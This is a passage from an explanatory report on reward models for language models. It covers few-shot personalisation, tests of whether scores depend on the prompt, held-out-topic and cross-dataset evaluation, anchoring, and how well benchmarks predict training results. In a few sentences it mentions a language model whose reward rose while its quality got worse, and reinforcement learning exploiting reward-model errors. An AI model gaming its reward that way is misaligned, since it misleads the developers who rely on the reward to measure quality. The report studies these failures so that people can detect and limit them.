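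In these trials, the comparisons to choose from came from much the same source as the test cases, so nearly all were relevant and random choice did well. But a random sample of how-to comparisons will never include a dose question, so for the how-to developer, deciding to label dose questions at all should matter far more than which rule picks the pairs. A random sample of dose questions, with responses that differ in caution, is probably a good start. An active rule is more useful when random pairs would mostly repeat what the model has already learned, as when 990 of 1,000 comparisons are about detail.

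### Adapting to a new user from a few comparisons

The most direct use of these methods in reward modelling so far is personalisation, where the cold start is a new user instead of a new prompt. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for user $h$ as $\phi(x,y)^\top w_h$. The developer first trains the shared features $\phi$ and each person's weights $w_h$ on comparisons from many people. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only $w_h$, using ordinary logistic regression. *LoRe* (2025) uses a similar design, with a few shared reward functions and a separate mix of them for each user.

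Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 10 comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30, and further comparisons helped only slightly.

They also prove a bound on how far the model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on the whole population. With a fixed number of people, the bound never reaches zero, even with unlimited comparisons from each. For a given total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different person. The table of 40 comparisons shows a similar result for prompts.

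Results from real people are more mixed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a study of 28 volunteers in which each person's weights were learned from 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose the personalised response over GPT-4o's original 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that has about six conversations per person. Much like DropoutNet, their method trains on simulated cold starts. During training it adapts to a user from 10% of that person's comparisons, measures the error on the other 90%, and adjusts the starting weights to improve the next adaptation. For new users it reached 64.9% accuracy, against 64.2% for one shared reward model. Newer text features raised the method's accuracy to 65.2%.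 Without the simulated cold starts, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.2%, so ordinary personalisation did worse than treating everyone alike with this little data.

On summaries of Reddit posts, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, the method scored 69.0% and the shared model 67.8%. This gain is much smaller than those on synthetic users, probably because real people's preferences overlap more and their choices are noisier. Accuracy also leaves room for improvement on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of personal preferences, where the best general model tested scored below 76% in every domain.

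Text about a user can sometimes replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate responses using only a person's past reviews. On data from Amazon, Yelp and Google, this method matched, to within noise, the strongest method that learned from the user's own comparisons. The score measured how closely the chosen text resembled what the user had actually written, which favours a method based on the user's writing.

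When comparisons are needed, the first few can show which known users the new one resembles. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) keeps a probability that the new user resembles each earlier user, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer, and picks the next question that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. A developer could do the same for a new kind of prompt, with earlier kinds of prompt in place of users. A few labels might then show whether people judge answers about doses like answers about fuse boxes or like answers about squeaky doors.

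In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) adapted reward models to subject areas instead of people. They trained first on general preferences, then on comparisons for one of four domains, such as business or academia. ChatGPT wrote an answer in each domain's style, and the answer in the target domain's style counted as preferred. A model could therefore do well by recognising a style, which is much easier than learning how people in that field weigh one quality against another.

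Adapting with a few labels works only if the shared features capture how people's criteria differ. Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, which had learned its features without information about who made each choice. With 10 comparisons per user, this was no better than not adapting. A reward model trained only on how-to questions could have the same weakness. If its hidden state barely encodes caution, refitting the scalar head on 40 dose comparisons will not help much, and the developer will need to train the lower layers on prompts where people's criteria differ.

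## Testing whether the score depends on the prompt

The how-to developer's original formula, 0.8 for each point of detail plus 0.2 for each point of caution, doesn't involve the prompt. The two sink responses would still score 2.6 and 1.4 if they were pasted under a request for a bedtime story. A reward model built on a language model takes the prompt as input, but ordinary training data do little to make its scores depend on the prompt. Anyone who plans to use the scores on new prompts should therefore test whether they change with the prompt.

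### Why training can succeed without the prompt

In most preference datasets, nearly every response appears under only one prompt. Call that prompt $x(y)$, take any reward $r$, and define

$$g(y)=r(x(y),y).$$

On every training comparison, $g$ gives the same gap as $r$, and therefore the same loss, even though it takes only the response as input. Prompt-free reward is the part of a score that depends only on the response. Unlike a prompt offset, it doesn't cancel from the gap, so it can lower the training loss by itself.

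A network could match $g$ by memorizing responses, but that wouldn't help it score new ones. More likely, it would rely on a simple feature that predicts the preferred response on most prompts. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of comparisons. A scorer that always scores the longer response 1.39 higher has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50/50.

Responses also tend to reveal what their prompts asked. An answer that mentions milligrams and a child's weight almost certainly responds to a question about a dose, so a scorer that sees only the response could in principle reward caution more in such answers. Scoring can therefore apply different criteria to different subjects without using the prompt, which makes every test below harder to interpret.

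### The prompt-swap test

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, on two of its training datasets. They computed the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the original prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on the original values. LeVine and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced prompts with random words.

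This result is compatible with scores that depend on the prompt. Suppose the sink responses score 2.6 and 1.4 under their own prompt, and −3.4 and −4.6 under the request for a bedtime story. Both scores have fallen by 6, so the model has clearly detected the mismatch, but the gap is still 1.2. It's also unclear what the gap should be when both responses are useless. We can learn more about people's criteria from a swap if both responses are still sensible answers to the new prompt.

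*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Its reward models learned from labels of correct and incorrect work instead of comparisons. One of these models ranked solutions in much the same order when the question was deleted. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 16 raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it.

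Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, generally changed the scores more than deleting it did. The model evidently compared the solution with the question when one was present. Deletion probably had little effect because a worked solution repeats most of the problem. A developer should therefore treat deletion and swapping as separate tests.

*Poolwise* (2026) sets out a finer range of substitutions, scoring each response under random prompts, the most similar prompts in the dataset, random prompts of about the same length, related prompts that ask for something else, and rewordings of the original. Matching the length helps because a random prompt may change the score just by being longer. The protocol measures changes in each response's score, so it would detect the fall of 6 in the bedtime-story example, which a test of the gap between two responses' scores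 would miss.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues go further and try to measure how much of each gap is prompt-free. For two given responses, they write the gap under prompt $x$ as a sum,

$$G(x)=F+R(x),$$

where $F$ is the prompt-free part and $R(x)$ the prompt-related part. They choose $F$ so that, once it has been subtracted, neither response has an advantage on average over the prompts that could have produced the pair:

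$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(G(x)-F)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

The rule comes from information theory. The preferences left in $R(x)$ must share no information with the model's average preference between the two responses and otherwise be as informative as possible.

The left side falls steadily as $F$ rises, so a binary search can find $F$ without training another model. Suppose the gap between the sink responses is 1.2 under their own prompt and 0.8 and 0.4 under two others, and the three prompts count equally. If scores lie between −5 and 5, $F$ must lie between −10 and 10. The search starts at the midpoint, 0, where the average probability is 0.69. This is above a half, so $F$ must be higher. At 5 the average is 0.02, so $F$ lies between 0 and 5. Further halving leads to 0.8. The gap of 1.2 under the responses' own prompt therefore splits into a prompt-free part of 0.8 and a prompt-related part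 of 0.4.

Subtracting the responses' average scores across prompts can mislead, because a few extreme scores can dominate an average. In an example from the paper, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 everywhere else. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response is better on 99.9% of prompts. Averaging probabilities instead gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which correctly favors the second response.

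### Changing which comparisons the model trains on

The training method prioritises comparisons with a small or negative prompt-free gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, counting only the part of the score that depends on the response alone. Training on these comparisons either strengthens the prompt-related part of the score or corrects a response-only bias towards the rejected response. Where the gap is already large, more training would mostly reinforce it.

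At each step, the algorithm samples comparisons, runs the binary search on each, and trains on those whose prompt-free gap is below a threshold. It returns the others to the dataset, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times. To set the threshold, it divides recent prompt-free gaps into a low and a high cluster and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them.

Two experiments used distorted versions of SHP, a public preference dataset. In one, the longer response won 80% of comparisons. In the other, Mao and colleagues copied half of the original comparisons and reversed the labels in the copies. If the longer response had won, they added "Give a response that is as short as possible" to the prompt and made the shorter one the winner. If the shorter response had won, they asked for the longest possible response instead. A scorer that uses only the response cannot rank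 both an original comparison and its reversed copy correctly.

They measured the results on RewardBench, a public benchmark of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased SHP | Llama 3.2, 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 public comparisons | Llama 3, 8B | 72% | 82% |
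| 300,000 public comparisons | Mistral, 7B | 66% | 75% |
| Unaltered SHP | Llama 3, 8B | 63% | 72% |

The figures are averages over three runs, and the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. The small model scored 52.0% with ordinary training and no reversed labels, so prioritization undid nearly all the damage from the reversed labels. It may have done so partly by avoiding the reversed comparisons, since Mao and colleagues say it favoured the original data, which were harder to learn. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

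On the length-biased data, prioritization raised the small models' accuracy from 36.4% to 45.1% on safety and from 29.8% to 31.1% on the harder chat comparisons, but both remained below the 50% expected from chance. The larger models are better evidence that the method is useful, though a higher benchmark score could still come from a weaker preference for length instead of better use of the prompt.

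### Limits of the additive split

Prompt-free and prompt-related reward may not add up to the total reward. If a response's length multiplies the value of its content, for example, the effect of length depends on the prompt, and no single number for a pair of responses can capture it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and don't use the prompt-related part as a score. When they tested the split on a multiplicative reward of this kind, it was inaccurate, but most comparisons in which the shorter response had won still received the smaller prompt-free gaps, so the training method would have favoured them.

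The answer also depends on how the developer weights the prompts. When the responses come from a language model that the developer can run, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability that the model would write both responses to it. A model asked about ibuprofen would almost never write seven steps for unblocking a sink. Unless the sample contains other sink questions, the original prompt gets nearly all the weight, and the whole gap of 1.2 counts as prompt-free. For other datasets, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts, so the result depends on the fixed weight they choose.

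The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. If the test uses only how-to questions with identical criteria, the score gap between two responses never changes, so the whole gap counts as prompt-free. That result would be correct for those questions but would not reveal problems with medical questions.

### RMGAP: prompts that make each response the best

A benchmark can avoid these difficulties by reusing the same responses across several prompts that call for different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses this method in 1,097 test instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

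Each instance starts from an existing prompt, for which language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, one that would make that response the most suitable of the four. In an instance about armed robbery, a terse, formal definition goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty explanation goes with a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases. Language models screened the material, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances.

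A response-only scorer ranks the four responses in the same order under all four prompts. Its top-ranked response is correct under exactly one of them, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. For any two responses A and B, A should rank higher under A's prompt and B under B's, but the scorer ranks the same one higher both times, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. Random scores would also average 25% and 50%, but measuring consistency distinguishes them from a response-only scorer's. Zhou and Li count an instance as consistent if the ranking is identical under three wordings of the same request. A response-only scorer would always be consistent, while random rankings of four responses would match across all three wordings only once in 576 cases.

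The benchmark covered 24 configurations, of which eight are ordinary reward models with a scalar head, two are models trained with DPO, and 14 use a language model as the judge. A listwise judge ranks all four responses at once, and a pointwise judge scores each from 1 to 10. A verifier is asked whether each response is good, and its probability of answering "yes" is the score.

| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
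|---|---|---|---|
| Any response-only scorer | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Twelve configurations exceeded 60% pairwise accuracy, and seven scored between 52% and 60%. RM-Mistral-7B and a listwise Llama 3.1 judge were almost exactly at both floors. Three pointwise judges fell below them, with pairwise accuracies of 30% to 45%. These judges give whole-number scores, so they often produce ties, which the benchmark counts as errors.

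If there are no ties, a model can treat each pair of responses in three ways across the two prompts. It can reverse its preference correctly, which gives two correct answers, keep the same preference, which gives one, or reverse it the wrong way, which gives none. A pairwise accuracy of 70% therefore means that correct reversals exceed wrong ones by 40% of all pairs. The best reward model did adapt to the prompt, but it may have kept the same preference in as many as 60% of pairs.

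Seven of the eight scalar models had a consistency between 49% and 60%, and the eighth scored 0.6%. If the eighth was RM-Mistral-7B, as its accuracy suggests, its rankings were close to random, which is a different fault from ignoring the prompt. The two DPO models came closer to the response-only pattern, with pairwise accuracies of about 55% and consistencies of 56% and 59%.

RMGAP is a demanding but narrow test. Its criteria concern style, and its prompts mostly signal what the person wants. The how-to developer's problem is harder, because a parent asking about ibuprofen may not mention caution. Models also wrote the prompts after being shown the target responses, so shared wording may make some answers easy to identify. The correct answers come from this procedure rather than from user votes.

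### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen the prompt's influence during training. They trained a decoder to predict an embedding of the prompt from features of the response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Length and flattery vary among responses to the same prompt, so they help little in predicting it, and the decoder should learn to ignore them. The prediction error $s(x,y)$ is low when the response contains a lot of information about the prompt.

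For a preferred response with score $r_c$ and error $s_c$, and a rejected one with $r_r$ and $s_r$, the new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r+k(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

Suppose the score gap is 1.2. The ordinary adjustment is then proportional to 0.23. If the preferred response matches the prompt better and the added term is −0.5, that factor rises to 0.33. If the term is +0.5, the factor falls to 0.15. The model therefore learns more from comparisons in which the preferred response also matches the prompt better.

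The published settings make the effect much stronger than in this example. For the larger model, $k$ is 64,000, and the method allows positive error differences of up to 0.005. A difference that large would add 320 to the gap and reduce the adjustment to practically zero. In effect, the method seems to select comparisons, much as Mao and colleagues' method does.

The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% for a nine-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 74.5% for a two-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues also rewrote good responses to be longer, then made equally polished versions that drifted off topic. The ordinary nine-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 64.2% with the new loss. This comparison tests relevance more directly than a random prompt swap, because only one of the two responses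 is off topic.

The decoder picked original responses over longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it picked the response that people preferred over the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time, so it does not measure quality. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that it adds information independent of the labels. They also warn that a false answer can match its prompt closely and that a good refusal may not. They switch off the extra term when the preferred response matches the prompt much worse than the rejected one, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in the smaller one. A dose answer that sends the parent to a pharmacist might also score too low because it doesn't match the prompt closely.

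The gains are also small compared with the differences between training set-ups. Lu and colleagues' ordinary reward model averaged 83.1% across RewardBench's categories, while Mao and colleagues' model reached 82% with prioritization. Both teams drew their comparisons from the same public dataset. Lu and colleagues used fewer of them but started from a different base model, Gemma 2, so a developer may gain as much from a better base model as from either remedy.

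### When prompt-free reward is legitimate

Some qualities are good on almost any prompt. People rarely want an answer that contradicts itself or stops halfway through a sentence. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 on every prompt, while caution has a weight of 0.5 on how-to questions and 1.5 on dose questions. If two responses differ only by one point of accuracy, their scores should differ by 1 on every prompt, so the whole gap is prompt-free. If they differ only by one point of caution, the gap should be 0.5 on how-to questions and 1.5 on dose questions. The prompt-free part is the average of those gaps, which is again 1 if the two kinds of prompt count equally.

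Prompt-free reward is harmful when a criterion should change with the prompt but doesn't. Mao and colleagues go too far in treating a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, since their method would postpone comparisons about accuracy along with those about length. A quality that people valued on every kind of prompt in a varied dataset is a good candidate to carry over to a new prompt. The developer therefore has to decide which criteria should change with the prompt before interpreting a test.

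### Running the tests on a reward model

The prompt swap is the easiest test to start with because it needs no training. The developer takes a few hundred held-out pairs and scores them under the original prompt, a rewording, a random prompt of similar length, and an altered prompt that both responses still reasonably answer. Rewording should hardly change the gap between the two responses' scores, and a random prompt should lower both scores. For the sink question, the altered prompt could add that the person has already poured in drain cleaner. The response that warns against mixing cleaners should then score higher relative to the other. If the gap stays at 1.2, it doesn't reflect a fact that would matter to most people.

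The next step is to train a response-only baseline, using the same network and comparisons but replacing every prompt with one fixed sentence. Suppose the full model gets 70% of 1,000 held-out comparisons right and the baseline gets 66%. If they disagree on 200 comparisons, the full model is right on 120 of these and the baseline on 80. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the prompt probably helps, but the baseline achieves most of the accuracy without it. A high baseline could mean that the labelers' criteria hardly varied, or that the prompts could be inferred from the responses. It also means that a good score on that test set is weak evidence that a model uses the prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* includes a similar check, using classifiers that see only style to confirm that style alone doesn't reliably identify the preferred response.

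Reversing the instruction gives the clearest result. For each of 100 pairs of responses, the developer writes one prompt that favours each response, such as a request for full steps and a request for a short list of what could go wrong. A scorer that ignores the prompt prefers the same response both times, so it gets exactly one answer right on every pair. Random scores would get both right on about 25 pairs. Ordinary accuracy would be about 50% in either case, so the number of pairs with both answers right is more informative. The developer should also repeat the test with each prompt reworded.

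A model can pass this test by following explicit requests and still miss a criterion that people leave unstated. To check for that, the developer needs pairs of responses that make sense for prompts on two different subjects. For example, one prompt might ask how much descaler to put in a kettle, and another how much medicine to give a child. For both prompts, one response says to follow the table on the packet, and the other adds advice to ring the helpline if anything is unclear. If the gap between the two responses' scores is the same for both prompts, the model is still using the how-to weights, and only people's choices on the medicine question can show whether those weights are wrong.

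## Measuring accuracy on kinds of prompt left out of training

To measure how well a reward model extrapolates, a developer can leave some comparisons out of training and check the model's pairwise accuracy on them. The result depends heavily on which comparisons the developer leaves out.

### Four ways to split the data

| Held out of training | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
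| Random comparisons | Which two responses form a pair | Often the prompt and both responses |
| Whole prompts | The prompt and its responses | Subjects, labelers and instructions |
| Whole topics | The subject and the kinds of response it brings | Labelers and instructions |
| Whole datasets | Usually all of these | The broad aim, such as helpfulness |

Holding out random comparisons is the easiest split and gives the highest scores. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the 36 comparisons from one of InstructGPT's rankings of nine responses, each response still appears in about seven training comparisons. A network that has memorized those responses can rank the held-out pairs without learning anything useful about other text. A low score on this split means training went wrong, but a high score is only weak evidence of accuracy on new prompts.

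Splitting the data by prompt puts all the comparisons for one prompt in either the training set or the test set. Near-copies of a prompt should also stay together, as should comparisons from one conversation, because the later ones repeat most of the earlier text. If the training prompts cover home repair but not medicine, accuracy on this split is a fair estimate of accuracy on a new question about a leaking tap, but not on one about ibuprofen.

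Holding out topics comes closer to the how-to developer's problem. The developer trains without fuse boxes, tests on fuse boxes, and repeats this for each of the other topics. Suppose accuracy is 58% on fuse boxes and 71%, 69%, 72% and 70% on the other four topics. The average is 68%, but the usual 95% prediction interval for a sixth topic runs from about 51% to 85%. Narrowing it would take more topics, because more comparisons within these five would hardly help. To apply the interval to medicine, the developer also has to assume that medicine is no more unusual than the topics already tested. The 58% is probably a better guide to dose questions than the average, because mistakes with fuse boxes are dangerous too.

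A subject can be very different from the training data and still be easy for a reward model. *Generalization Analogies*, a 2023 study of 69 shifts between training and test data, found that reward models did remarkably well on the most extreme shifts. This was partly because they favoured text to which a language model assigns high probability, which is a useful shortcut in many subjects. But even the better training methods scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts designed to expose particular failures. A developer should therefore hold out some topics where people's criteria are likely to differ from those in the training data, even if the wording looks familiar.

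In an early translation experiment that separated prompt shift from response shift, LeVine and colleagues (2023) also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 percentage points in English, 10.8 with translated prompts and 20.0 with translated responses. With moderately unfamiliar responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavily scrambled responses, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. A reward model may therefore be most overconfident about responses that are only somewhat unusual.

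### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues held out whole datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic's, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each Llama or Qwen reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category. The datasets differ a lot. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people.

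The table gives accuracies for Llama models with eight billion parameters, trained on the original helpfulness labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 79.3% to 61.0% on Anthropic's data, partly because that test is harder. Even a model trained on Anthropic's data reaches only 72.6% there, so training on a different dataset accounts for 11.7 of the 18.3 points lost. Across all the datasets and both model families, the loss from training on a different dataset averages 5.2 points, with 8.4 for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness average is low partly because models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the model trained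 on PKU-SafeRLHF on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, by up to 7.3 points.

The study's main question was what happens when the labels come from a weaker model. A small reward model learned from half of each dataset and then labeled the other half, which served as training data for a large one. Le and colleagues used three measures:

- The raw gain is the large model's accuracy minus the small model's on the dataset used for training.
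- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the large model lost, relative to the small one, on the dataset used for training.

The net score matters for methods such as SEAM, in which the large model writes reasons to help the small one choose labels. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, SEAM gained 9.95 points on Anthropic's data but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3 itself, a net score of −5.72.

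Several gains on familiar data didn't carry over to RAIL. With ordinary training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the large Llama model beat the small one by 3.09 points on that dataset but did no better on RAIL. A method that encourages confident predictions raised accuracy by 3.26 points on the harmlessness data and lowered it by 0.31 on RAIL. That drop is within the variation between training runs, so it's safer to conclude that the gain didn't transfer than that the method did harm.

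### Anchoring the hidden states

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features with ones peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the reward model for moving its hidden states away from the copy's. If $h_t$ is the reward model's last-layer hidden state at token $t$ of a response, $h_t^0$ is the frozen copy's, $d$ is the number of hidden numbers and $T$ the number of response tokens, the penalty for each response is

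$$\frac{\lambda}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_t^0\rVert^2.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, the weakest of the three strengths they tried, because it performed best in nearly every test. Anchoring added about 14% to training time in one typical run and added no computation to scoring.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. The averages are more informative, because those comparisons overlap. The net transfer score equals the out-of-distribution gain whenever the large model loses nothing on its own dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, large models trained in the ordinary way on the small model's labels scored 6.37 points below models trained on the target dataset. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.45, and models trained on the original labels had a gap of 5.22. So anchoring removed most of the extra loss from using the small model's labels, but the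 larger loss from changing datasets remained. The how-to developer has labels from people, so these averages don't show how much anchoring would help.

The benefit was much larger in some cases. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%. It also raised how often the same models picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses, from 45.2% to 48.9%.

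Anchoring can also fail. The large model mentioned earlier, which gained on HelpSteer3, was an anchored Qwen model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it scored 56.8%, while its small teacher and the large model with ordinary training each scored 59.4%. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer did not fix this. A large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 58.4%, so weak labels were not the main problem. The labelers for the two datasets probably preferred different things, and preserving pretrained features provides no information about what the new labelers prefer.

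### What public benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks can test a reward model on prompts from sources other than its training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random choice scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

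*Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the strongest ordinary reward model in its comparison, with 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains that RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite distracting length and style, while JudgeBench emphasizes factual and logical correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons averages 96.0% on RM-Bench. A model with high averages can still have weak areas; on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking precise instructions.

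Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
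| Nine from the language model's family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the same family, with comparisons from another source | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the smallest improvements. The second row is closest to the how-to developer's case, because the prompts used in reinforcement learning came from a different source than the comparisons. The two reward models in that row produced about half to three quarters of the usual improvement. But two models is a small sample, and their training data differed in its responses and labels as well as its prompts.

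Other work also finds a weak link between accuracy and results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with those results. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but a language model trained with one kept improving, while the same model trained with the other got much worse even as its reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable.

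Accuracy can be a weak predictor of how useful a reward model is in training, partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do little harm and others a great deal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by their likely harm, which usually improves the correlation with training results but can still leave it weak. *Personalized RewardBench*, which covers personal preferences, reports a stronger correlation than other benchmarks with performance in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore use a benchmark score to rule out poor reward models, then test the remaining ones in the intended use.

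### Testing where two reward models disagree

Two good reward models agree on most comparisons, so most of the labels in a random test can't show which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the comparisons on which models disagreed most strongly. They took 1,000 prompts from public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them into harder variants, and collected five responses to each. Ten reward models scored every response, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores from 0 to 1.

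When reward models A and B score the same two responses to a prompt, their discrepancy is the absolute difference between A's reward gap and B's. If A scores the first response 0.5 higher and B scores the second 0.3 higher, the discrepancy is 0.8. Luo and colleagues kept the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models, which gave 450 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking. Claude's judgment matched the majority vote of three researchers in 94.5% of a sample of 200 cases.

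The ranking differed sharply from that of RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |

The last column covers only cases where two models prefer opposite responses, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary prompts. In each case one model must be right and the other wrong, so the average agreement is 50% however good the models are. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%. Suppose two reward models rank 1,000 ordinary comparisons, agree on 900 and are both right on 750 of those. If the first is right on 70 of the other 100, the models' accuracies are 82% and 78% overall, but 70% and 30% on the disagreements. Labelers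 normally disagree much more often than Claude and the researchers did, which is another sign that the selected cases are unusual.

The rescaling may also affect the ranking, because it uses each model's lowest and highest scores over all prompts, and that range includes the prompt offsets. If a model's offsets vary widely, its gaps within each prompt shrink after rescaling, and most of the selected cases will be those where the other model is confident. The method is still useful for finding bad errors, which best-of-N and reinforcement learning tend to exploit. But *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 49 kinds of real request, ranks the method's top model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, only 14th of 19, so the method's ranking alone isn't enough for a developer to choose a reward model.

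To compare two models' ordinary accuracy, a developer can sample their disagreements at random instead of taking the largest. Finding the disagreements requires no labels. If two models disagree on 10% of dose comparisons and labelers side with the first on 70 of 100 sampled disagreements, its accuracy is higher by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. Using the 100 labels on random dose comparisons would give a standard error of 3.1. Neither way of choosing disagreements can find errors the models share. For example, two reward models trained on the same how-to data could both score cautious dose answers too low, and those cases would never be selected.

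### How many labels a test needs

An estimate of absolute accuracy needs a random sample of the comparisons the reward model will face. With accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent labels, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 labels, 4.5 with 400, and 2 with 2,000. Several labels on the same pair reduce the margin less than the same number of labels on different pairs. If the 100 labels come from four people judging each of 25 pairs, and the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.2, the margin is 11.4 points instead of 9.

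A small test can easily miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose the reward model scores 72% on 2,000 how-to comparisons and 64% on 100 dose comparisons. The 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is 9.6 points, so the developer can't rule out that accuracy is the same on both. In Le and colleagues' failed Qwen case, the anchored model gained 0.33 points on HelpSteer3, which is three of the 915 test comparisons.

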